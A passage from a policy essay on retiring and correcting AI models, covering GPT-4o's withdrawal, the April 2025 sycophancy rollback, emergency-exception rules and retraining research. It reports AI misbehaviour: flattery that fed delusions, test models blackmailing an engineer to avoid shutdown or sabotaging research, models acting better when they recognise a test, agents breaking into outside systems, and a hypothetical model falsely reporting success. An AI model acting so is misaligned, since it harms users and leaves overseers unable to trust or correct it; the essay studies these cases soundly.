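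Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use GPT-4o in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Fifteen days is not "plenty of notice". Users had known since August that the model might be retired, but they could not plan around a warning without a date. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3 a few months later, so longer notice in ChatGPT was evidently practical.

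After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, its API still offered some dated snapshots of the model, the newest from November 2024. Wu found that OpenAI had never released a snapshot of the later version used in ChatGPT, although it had said in March 2025 that it planned to. API users therefore had access only to earlier versions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to recreate the model through the API.

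### What users said they lost

The protest was about work as well as companionship. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% an emotional attachment. One creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Users' rights came up in 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 15% of the others. OpenAI could have avoided much of that complaint by leaving the old model in the menu for a few months.

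Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an AI model to classify them, though the classifications have been only partly checked. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. In posts that made a demand, people asked OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions 46% of the time, to keep or restore access 42% of the time, and for compensation or similar remedies only about 1% of the time.

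The protesters were also a small group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, out of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. These studies show why committed users objected, but they don't measure how common their feelings were.

Some evidence suggests that losing a model can harm users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases in which a company changed or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship, including GPT-4o's removal. For 19 of the cases, it compares Reddit posts from the 90 days before the change with posts from the two weeks after. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feelings rose immediately. The reaction was worse on several measures when the company gave no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or continued access to the old model. But the study measured the language of whole communities, so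 the rise may reflect unhappy people coming to the forums rather than anyone becoming more unwell.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies and finds many accounts of grief like that after a breakup, but calls its conclusions preliminary. The evidence for giving notice is a little more direct. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached.

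The retirement date should also be definite. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people who thought a change to their chatbot was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves had more closure. By restoring GPT-4o without an end date, OpenAI may have helped people who needed more time for their work but encouraged others to hope the model would stay for good.

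### OpenAI's case

OpenAI (2026) gave two main reasons for the February retirement. It had used feedback about GPT-4o to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, more customisable and better at creative work. And only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, so retiring it would let OpenAI concentrate on the models most people used.

These are good reasons to retire the model eventually. A company that had to maintain every old version would have less time to improve the current one, and paying users had a fair chance to compare the two models during the six months when both were in the menu.

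The 0.1% figure is less persuasive than it looks because free users could not choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI counted all users and 5% of them paid, then 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o used it. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number of people was probably higher, since ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. Low use is also a better reason to retire a model than to retire it in 15 days.

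Safety gave some people at OpenAI a stronger reason to want GPT-4o gone. VentureBeat describes a researcher there who called the model "insufficiently aligned" and argued that users defended it partly because it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. But OpenAI did not cite safety in its January announcement, so it is fair to judge this as an ordinary retirement.

### Preserved weights and Opus 3

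In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of any it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement. Staff ask the model about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and store the answers with the weights. Anthropic does not promise to act on those preferences.

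Anthropic gave several reasons. Retiring a model takes it away from users who value it and researchers who could study it. Some Claude models had also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Most speculatively, Anthropic thinks models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic then published a support page for them. The page is useful regardless, but the interview is weak evidence of what a model wants, and Anthropic itself says the answers can depend on the context.

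Keeping a model's weights is cheap. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping them is a sensible minimum for every provider because it makes a mistaken retirement reversible. It could also help researchers, since *AI model history is being lost* warns that people will be unable to go back to models that companies offered only through their own servers. But stored weights don't help customers or outside researchers unless Anthropic runs the model again, and Anthropic's promise to keep them lasts only as long as the company exists.

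Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of the Claude app and to API customers who asked for it, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter after its answers in an interview expressed interest in sharing its reflections. The company said it chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers found it unusually appealing, and it did not promise the same for other models. A company can therefore keep a model available after formally retiring it, but customers can't count on this.

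### The cost of an idle model

Anthropic says it can't keep every model available because the cost grows "roughly linearly" with the number of models it serves. The extra cost comes largely from computers that sit idle rather than from answering more questions, since people who lose an old model will mostly send the same questions to a new one.

Suppose one server can handle 100 requests at once. A popular model with 10,000 requests in progress keeps 100 servers fully busy. For an old model with ten requests in progress, the provider still has to load the weights onto a whole server, and it keeps a second ready in case the first fails. The old model uses only 5% of the two servers' capacity, so each of its requests takes up 20 times as much hardware as a request to the popular model.

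Ten old models like this would occupy 20 servers to handle 100 requests, which a single server running the popular model could handle. Each additional model requires two more servers, so Anthropic's claim is plausible for models that few people use. The provider's staff also have to maintain software and filters for each model.

But a cost that grows linearly can still be small. In this example, one old model adds 2% to the hardware cost. A provider could reduce this by running the model in fewer places or accepting slower replies, or it could charge the remaining users more. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity is a version of charging more. It suits a company with a valuable product built on the model much better than a person who wants to keep talking to GPT-4o.

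GPT-4o was also still getting substantial use. If 100,000 people each sent it ten messages a day, and each reply took ten seconds, about 116 replies would be in progress on average. That is already more than one of the example's servers could handle. OpenAI also had to keep GPT-4o running for business customers until 3 April. Giving everyone the same date would have cost the company some money, but probably not much.

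### Two rules applied to GPT-4o

A replacement test would have checked whether GPT-5 and its successors could do what people used GPT-4o for. The best available evidence is *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), which compared GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models in 14 scripted conversations about mental health and companionship. Each model went through every conversation five times, and an AI grader scored the replies out of ten.

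GPT-4o scored 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41). In the early turns of a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o's crisis score was 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70), and much worse in a conversation about panic attacks.

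A regulator that required the replacement to match GPT-4o on every measure would have rejected GPT-5-mini, even though it was better at spotting people in danger, while one that looked at the overall result would probably have accepted it. Neither decision would have settled the users' complaint, because users can dislike a model's manner even when it scores equally well for empathy. GPT-5-mini was also not the model most GPT-4o users moved to, so OpenAI would have needed to repeat the comparison with GPT-5.2.

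A replacement test should not have required OpenAI to reproduce GPT-4o's flattery, which was most obvious in the update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Requiring companies to publish how the old and new models compare would be more useful than making retirement depend on the result. Users could then see what was likely to change. People who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support, for example, would have learned that its successor gave riskier advice about panic attacks.

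A permission rule like the FCC's would have had its clearest effect in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5. To do that under the rule, OpenAI would have had to apply at least a month earlier, which would have told competitors about the launch. It would more likely have applied on launch day and offered both models while it waited. If the regulator had published the application immediately and nobody had intervened, OpenAI could have removed GPT-4o on 7 September.

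If the same timetable had applied in January 2026, it would have moved the removal from 13 February to 1 March at the earliest. Thousands of users would probably have objected, and a review as long as the one for Verizon's copper lines would have lasted until about mid-May. OpenAI would then very likely have received permission, because its users had newer models in the same app and could switch to Claude or Gemini.

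The permission rule would therefore have given users more time but would not have saved the model. A fixed notice period could give them the same time without requiring a regulator to read thousands of objections. The 90 days OpenAI gave for o3 would be a reasonable minimum for a consumer app when a model has no urgent fault. OpenAI could have closed GPT-4o to new users at the start of that period and helped existing users export their conversations before it ended.

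## Urgent corrections and the safety exception

If a model is encouraging people's delusions, leaving it in place for a 90-day notice period may hurt someone every day. Rules on notice and retirement therefore need a safety exception, which lets a provider skip a duty when safety requires it. A provider must be able to use the exception at any time without prior approval, but must not be able to use it to drop an unprofitable model or an unwelcome customer.

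### The April 2025 update, day by day

The best-documented urgent correction is OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI explained the withdrawal briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after an outage.

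During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

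For example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main measure and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main measure counts for 90%, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If the two measures count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. It later admitted this was the wrong decision.

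| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored users' reactions and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving; changed its system instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first explanation |
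| Friday 2 May | Published the longer explanation |

OpenAI said the faulty version of ChatGPT could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that it supported delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a rare kind of harmful reply could have reached many people.

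OpenAI promised to tell users about future updates to ChatGPT's models, including "subtle" ones, and to explain their known limitations. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over bad behaviour even if users seemed to like the model. These were sensible promises, but OpenAI did not commit to a specific notice period.

### What a notice rule would have changed

If the law had required two weeks' notice before OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI would have announced the update on 24 April and released it on 8 May. If volunteers could have tried it in the meantime, some might have noticed the flattery, as the expert testers partly did. But the users in OpenAI's trial had liked the model, so a delay would have helped only if someone was looking for the problem.

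The same rule would have made the reversal much slower. If OpenAI had released the update anyway and then had to give two weeks' notice from 28 April, the faulty model would have stayed in service until 12 May, more than two weeks in total instead of about four days. Under a two-month rule like the EU's for payment contracts, it would have stayed in service until late June.

One solution is to exempt reversals, in which a provider returns customers to the previous version of a model. Customers were using that version only days earlier, so they already know how it behaves. The exemption should cover only versions that customers used recently, perhaps within the past month. Otherwise a provider could switch everyone to an old model that is cheaper to run and claim the exemption.

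Exempting reversals solves only half the problem, because OpenAI's quickest remedy was to write new system instructions on Sunday night, which its customers had never tested. If the notice rule covered instructions, it would have forbidden that edit despite the exemption. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't help if that version has the same fault. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, and it described the restored version only as "more balanced". If someone finds an attack that works on every version, the provider has no safe one to restore and needs to add a filter or stop the service.

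### How telephone companies handle emergencies

A storm can cut off telephone service before a company can ask the FCC's permission, so the FCC has a separate procedure for emergencies. The eCFR's *§ 63.60 Definitions* defines an emergency as an interruption that is due to conditions beyond the carrier's control and lasts more than 60 days without the carrier restoring the service or providing a comparable one.

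The carrier must file a request as soon as practicable, and no later than 65 days after the event. *Emergency discontinuance, reduction, or impairment of service*, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires the carrier to identify the service and area affected, describe the cause and how long it will probably last, and show that it could not reasonably have foreseen the problem in time to prevent it. The carrier must also describe any substitute service, the effect on customers' rates, and its efforts to restore service.

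Permission to interrupt service takes effect on the day the carrier files and lasts for 60 days, unless the FCC objects within 15 days. To renew it, the carrier must write to the FCC at least ten days before it expires, show that the conditions will probably continue, and explain what it has done to restore service.

In its 2026 order, the FCC refused to fast-track requests for permanent closure that a carrier includes in its first emergency filing, because that would leave customers too little time to object. The order did make it easier for a carrier that already has emergency permission to end the service permanently, if the service has had no customers or reasonable requests for 60 days and an adequate replacement is available throughout the area. This change did not take effect with the rest of the order, and the eCFR still showed the old definitions in August 2026.

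Public Knowledge and a telephone workers' union wanted the FCC to wait six months instead of 60 days, and to require each customer's explicit consent. The FCC thought this would be too burdensome, since some customers might not reply or might have moved away. That is a fair objection to requiring consent, but the test of having no customers is also weak, because people whose telephone has been dead for two months may have left for that reason. The test would be even worse for AI, because a model that the provider has switched off can't have any users.

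Emergency permission can also last a long time. AT&T applied for it in Los Angeles in September 2025 after thousands of thefts and acts of vandalism, then asked to renew it in November and again in January. The thefts were also disrupting repairs. Even with a 60-day limit, service may not be restored within 60 days if the permission can be renewed.

### Adapting the emergency rule to AI

The FCC's procedure is a good model for AI, but its definition of an emergency is not. OpenAI trained the faulty GPT-4o update and chose to release it, so the cause was not beyond its control. The incident might also have failed the foreseeability test, since OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something odd. Applying the telephone rule to AI unchanged could therefore deny OpenAI an emergency exception because it had been careless, and leave users with the harmful model.

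An AI rule should instead be based on the danger to people. A provider should be able to act immediately if it reasonably believes that serious harm is likely during the notice period and that a smaller step, such as a filter, would not prevent it. If the provider's carelessness caused the danger, a regulator can penalise that separately.

OpenAI's retirement policy for API models already has a safety exception. When OpenAI uses it, the company promises as much notice as reasonably possible and says it will always email affected customers. But the policy does not define a safety concern, entitle customers to see the evidence behind one, or name an outside reviewer for the decision. It also sets no date for restoring the model or offering a comparable one.

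This flexibility is reasonable in a voluntary policy, because OpenAI could have promised no notice at all, but it would be a serious weakness in a law, because the company would decide when its own duty applied.

### Commercial decisions in disguise

Providers often have both safety and commercial reasons for the same decision. An old model may be expensive to run and easier to misuse than its successor. A provider can nearly always find some safety test on which the old model does worse than the new one, so such a comparison should not be enough to invoke the exception. The provider should have to explain why the danger requires immediate action.

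That would be difficult if the provider had known about the fault for months. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, so in January it would have struggled to argue that another 90 days was too dangerous. New evidence could still justify a sudden decision, even about an old model.

A provider could also use the exception against a single customer. If Anthropic had called its withdrawal of Claude from Windsurf a safety measure, it should have had to show why Claude was more dangerous there than in similar coding tools. A provider could sometimes justify singling out a customer, such as one that has removed safeguards or runs a companion app for vulnerable people. But unequal treatment is a good reason for a regulator to look more closely.

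Too much suspicion of safety claims would also be dangerous, because a provider that expects a large fine whenever its fears turn out to be exaggerated may leave a harmful model running while it gathers more evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI had users' reactions and its own monitoring to go on after two days, but no thorough study of the harm. A regulator should penalise a provider for inventing a danger or hiding its real motive, but not for an honest mistake.

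### Testing the remedies

The least burdensome safeguard is a written reason. On the day it acts, the provider could state what behaviour it found, which models and customers are affected, and what it changed. A fuller account could follow within two weeks. This timetable looks practical, since OpenAI published its first explanation two days after its Sunday-night edit and a longer one three days later. As with notices about filters, the provider could disclose only to the regulator any details that would help an attacker.

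Requiring a written reason won't stop a provider determined to misuse the safety exception, because a plausible safety justification is easy to write. The requirement works better if the regulator reviews the test results and internal messages afterwards. The FCC's 15 days may be enough to spot an obviously bad claim, but an AI regulator would probably need longer to test a model. The correction should stay in place during the review unless the regulator finds that the correction is itself dangerous, for instance because a hospital has lost a tool it needs immediately.

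A time limit addresses the risk that emergency measures quietly become permanent. After 60 days, a provider that had added a broad filter could remove it, narrow it, or submit new evidence and ask for a renewal. To keep the filter permanently, the provider would follow the ordinary procedure, and the filter could stay on in the meantime if the danger continued.

A duty to restore service has to require comparable service, not the return of the faulty model. In the April case, returning to the previous version was enough. If no safe version exists, the provider could restore only the safe functions, or offer a different model while it works on a correction. The provider should not bring back a dangerous model just to give customers the rest of their notice period.

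Customers would still lose time to prepare, and the provider might save money by cutting their notice short. A rule could address both problems by requiring the provider to offer the replacement at the old model's price for the notice period customers missed, and to refund those who can't use it. For OpenAI's main API models, an immediate withdrawal would mean six months at the old price. Providers would gain less from claiming a false emergency, but could still withdraw an unsafe model immediately. The cost would also deter some withdrawals that are justified, so the price guarantee should be modest and not cover customers' lost profits.

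These safeguards suit businesses better than people who use an app. A business may notice that a filter has blocked its work and ask for a review, while someone using ChatGPT may just receive a worse answer. For consumer apps, the regulator should review at least some emergency changes without waiting for a complaint.

### When a regulator or court says stop

Sometimes an official will order the withdrawal. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and a provider that does not comply risks a fine. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission may start investigating OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The companies' AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models,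 and three other firms.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the agents' behaviour as a test of the new powers. The reach of those powers is still unclear, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. An investigation does not require a provider to withdraw a model, so a provider that stopped serving European customers only because the Commission was investigating should have to rely on its own safety reasons.

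If the Commission restricts a model, a duty of continuity should give way, but only as far as the restriction goes. An order about the European market would not by itself excuse a provider from serving customers in Brazil. The provider could use the safety exception there if the Commission's evidence showed that the model was dangerous everywhere, but should not if the order concerned only a European paperwork requirement.

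Customers could still claim compensation. American contract law generally excuses a company if a government order makes its promised service impracticable, but the excuse may fail if the company's own fault led to the order. This is sensible because a customer should not be able to make OpenAI run a prohibited model, but may deserve compensation if OpenAI's carelessness led to the prohibition.

Telephone law offers a partial precedent for deciding which authority prevails. Once the FCC has let a carrier end an interstate service, a state can't require the carrier to keep it running. A federal AI law would need a similar rule, but it would also have to cover a harder case that the telephone rule doesn't address, in which one authority orders a provider to stop and another orders it to continue. The order to stop should normally prevail while a court resolves the conflict, because the provider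 can restore a model later but can't undo an injury.

A court's finding needs more care than a regulator's order, because a jury's award of damages to someone harmed by a chatbot does not automatically forbid the provider from serving the model to others. An injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) might forbid it. The provider could treat the jury's finding as evidence of danger, but it should still have to explain why a correction or a filter would not be enough.

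### What the ChatGPT lawsuits already do

Courts may soon face these questions about ChatGPT. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states used the same lawyers, and their complaints contain many identical passages. Florida filed a similar case in June.

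Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that the eight states want strong safeguards. California's attorney general also sued in November, calling OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Courts can order a defendant to end a public nuisance, so California's suit could in principle lead to OpenAI having to change or withdraw a model.

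People who say ChatGPT harmed them have sued too. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, and its co-counsel filed four private suits on 14 October, after a dozen earlier ones. California has brought many of the earlier cases together in one coordinated proceeding. The allegations are unproven, but they already give OpenAI a reason to act.

Suppose a provider learns that its model sometimes encourages self-harm. If the provider keeps the model running, the families of people who are hurt later may sue and show that it knew. Business customers may complain if the model is withdrawn, but their contracts usually limit what they can claim. Liability therefore gives the provider a reason to withdraw the model. A continuity duty with heavy penalties would give it a reason not to, and could make it choose between breaking the duty and risking someone's life.

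Providers also face pressures other than liability. The states argue that OpenAI used sycophancy to keep people engaged and build dependency, which would give it a commercial reason to leave a harmful model in place. The threat of a lawsuit may come too late or seem too remote to prompt a correction. But OpenAI reversed the April update months before a family brought the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT, so a provider's own monitoring and the public reaction can sometimes be enough.

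Fear of lawsuits may also keep a provider from calling a model's retirement a safety measure, since plaintiffs could use that explanation against it. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states' complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident. This risk discourages false safety claims, but also honest ones. The deterrent is weaker when a provider cuts off a business customer, because it can blame the customer's conduct instead of its own model.

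Congress could reduce this problem by protecting the emergency filing from use as proof of fault. It similarly bars people suing for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence. The protection should not cover the test results, internal messages or model weights behind the filing. People who believe a model harmed them may need those to prove it, so a provider should have to preserve them even after switching off the model.

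## Planned retraining under a continuity duty

Most corrections to a model are planned. A provider may learn that its model flatters people a little too often, or exaggerates how well it did on a long task, and prepare a fix for the next version. If nobody is in immediate danger, the safety exception does not apply, so a continuity duty would fully cover the change.

### How retraining changes behaviour

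To stop a model from flattering people, the provider has to train it further and then check what has changed. AI assistants "aren't programmed like normal software", as Anthropic puts it, so an engineer can't find and delete a line of code that causes the flattery.

The provider first defines the fault precisely enough to test for it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), for example, defines flattery as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth. The provider then writes prompts that tempt the model to give in, such as a message from someone who insists that a wrong answer is right. It can give the model good replies to imitate, or reward the model's own replies when they hold firm. The provider tests the result on new prompts, checks that the model can still do other things, and tries again if it can't.

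Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small open models, including flattery, deception and compliance with harmful requests. Anthropic reports that nearly all the agents' methods for correcting flattery trained the model on its own less flattering replies. The agents found a fix for every fault, and each fix also worked on a test the agents had never seen. But when the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

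The researchers rejected any fix that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that the fixes may still have damaged abilities the researchers didn't measure.

Retraining can have side effects partly because training examples usually have more than one thing in common. Suppose a provider trains a model on 2,000 replies that politely contradict the user. If most of them are also short, the model may become terse. If the user is wrong in all of them, the model may start contradicting users who are right. The provider can prevent this by adding examples in which the user is right, but only if it anticipates the problem.

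Anthropic has studied a way to confine potentially dangerous knowledge to separate modules, which a provider could switch on or off. That might allow some corrections without changing the rest of the model. It would probably help less with flattery, which can affect an answer on any subject.

### Lessons from the blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic published tests using fictional scenarios in which models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Claude and for ways to correct it. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had not taught the models how to behave when they could use tools such as email.

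Researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then used three tests to measure how often it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
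| A larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The plain examples helped surprisingly little, even though they all showed a model doing the right thing in a situation very like the test. Examples that explained the reasons worked much better. In the advice set, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the examples looked quite unlike the test, but they worked as well as a set 28 times the size.

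To prepare the data, Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude had been treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs often do in science fiction.

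The most important result for a continuity duty is that training on situations like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such situations, almost never used blackmail in the test. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. A narrow fix can therefore make a model look safe while much of its misbehaviour remains.

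Most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the methods worked. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, sounds more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because some training carries over to new situations and some does not. Developers can't yet reliably predict which training will carry over without trying it.

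### Why a provider can't declare every effect

Even thorough tests miss rare faults. If a retrained model gives a new kind of harmful answer in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. At that rate, a product with ten million conversations a day would produce about 100 such answers daily.

A longer test would catch more rare faults but would not help much if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses an attempt by Lindsey's team to counter this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may learn less by reading what it writes.

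Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that OpenAI's tests gave the company little insight into what it was changing inside ChatGPT before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Goodfire works on tools for looking inside models, so it has an interest in saying this, but OpenAI's own account supports the claim.

A law can reasonably require a provider to disclose what it meant to change, which tests it ran and the results. If the law required a complete list of each update's effects, providers would probably break it almost every time.

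### Preserve, keep or disclose

A continuity duty could require a provider to preserve a model's behaviour, keep the old snapshot available, or disclose the differences it has measured. The choice matters most when some users like the behaviour the provider wants to remove.

A laboratory that has spent months checking that a model reads its test results correctly has the strongest case for preserving the model's behaviour. But a continuity duty that protected the laboratory would also let someone who enjoys constant praise object to a less flattering model. A company whose sales assistant hides a product's defects could complain when the assistant became honest. Security testers and criminals could both object when the model stopped writing attack code.

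This duty would also push providers towards the wrong kind of correction, because the easiest way to comply would be a narrow fix that changed the model's behaviour only on the known fault. Teaching the model to reason better about ethics might work much better, but it could change answers on thousands of subjects, and any of those changes might bring a complaint. The law could reasonably require providers to preserve technical features, such as the format in which a model returns data, because providers can specify and test those exactly.

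If the provider only has to keep the old snapshot available, it can correct the new version freely and let customers decide when to move. This is a good compromise for most changes of tone or style. But the customers who stay behind are not a random sample. Those who most enjoy flattery, perhaps including those it harms most, have the strongest reason to stay with a flattering model. A business may keep using a deceptive model because it hasn't noticed the deception. If the old model writes malware and the new one refuses, attackers will choose the old one.

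The case for letting customers keep a flawed model temporarily depends partly on who would be hurt. An adult who knows that a model flatters people could reasonably keep using it for a while, since the harm falls mainly on that person. The argument is much weaker for a child or someone with delusions, and it fails for malware, because the victims never agreed to take the risk. A business may know that its model misreports its work, but the business's clients usually don't.

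A disclosure duty would let the provider release the correction as soon as it was ready, as long as it published test results for both versions. For flattery, the provider could report how often each version agreed with a user's false statement. For harmful requests, it could publish refusal rates by category without revealing which prompts had worked. Users who preferred the old behaviour would still lose it, but they would know what had changed and could look for another assistant. Deception is the hardest of the three to disclose, because a model that deceives users may also deceive testers.

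Progress on one test should not hide failure on another in the published results. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues measure how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a fix closes on each test, then combine these figures with a geometric mean. If a fix closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero because it is the cube root of the three figures multiplied together. A regulator could ask for a similar measure alongside the separate results.

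Disclosing a fault does not correct it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, during tests run without their cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the causes included motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards.

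### A flaw discovered on 1 March

Suppose a provider discovers that a popular model snapshot falsely reports success on one task in 500. Customers run a million tasks a day on the snapshot, so it produces 2,000 false reports a day. The law requires the provider to keep a snapshot available for six months after announcing its retirement, and the provider can't announce the retirement until a replacement is ready.

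The provider releases a corrected snapshot four weeks later, on 29 March, which is a plausible timetable. In an experiment Anthropic described in August 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 took 60 hours to find a method that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 nearly as well aligned as the released one, by the study's measures. The method needed just over 2,000 training examples. A subtle fault in a finished model could take longer to correct, and the provider would still have to test the whole model before release.

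If the six-month rule has no exception, the flawed snapshot stays in service until 29 September, 212 days after the provider discovered the flaw. The rule accounts for 184 of those days.

The provider could also add a filter on 15 March that compares the model's reports with the error messages from its tools and catches 80% of the false reports. The snapshot would still run until 29 September, but only 400 false reports a day would reach customers. A strict duty to preserve behaviour might forbid even this filter.

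Alternatively, the law could treat the corrected snapshot as a continuation of the same service and let the provider require every customer to move to it within 30 days. The flaw would then end on 28 April, after 58 days.

| Approach | Flaw ends | Days in service | False reports reaching customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | 29 September | 212 | 424,000 |
| Filter from 15 March | 29 September | 212 | 107,200 |
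| Required move within 30 days | 28 April | 58 | 116,000 |
| Filter and required move | 28 April | 58 | 45,600 |

These totals assume that customers keep using the snapshot at the same rate until it ends. In practice, many would leave once they heard about the flaw, so the totals are probably too high, especially for the longer periods. The filter alone does slightly better than requiring everyone to move, but it would do worse if it caught less than about 78% of the false reports.

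If the six months started on 1 March, when the provider discovered the flaw, the service would end 28 days earlier. Without a filter, that would prevent 56,000 false reports. Customers would still have about five months to test the replacement.

Moving customers quickly has drawbacks too. If the corrected snapshot failed at an extra 1% of tasks, that would add 10,000 failures a day, five times the number of false reports. Customers could see most of those failures and try again, while a false report may go unnoticed for months.

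A sensible rule would allow the filter immediately, stop new customers from adopting the flawed snapshot, and require most existing customers to move within 30 days. Customers who showed that their own checks caught the false reports could take the full six months.

### What old models are good for

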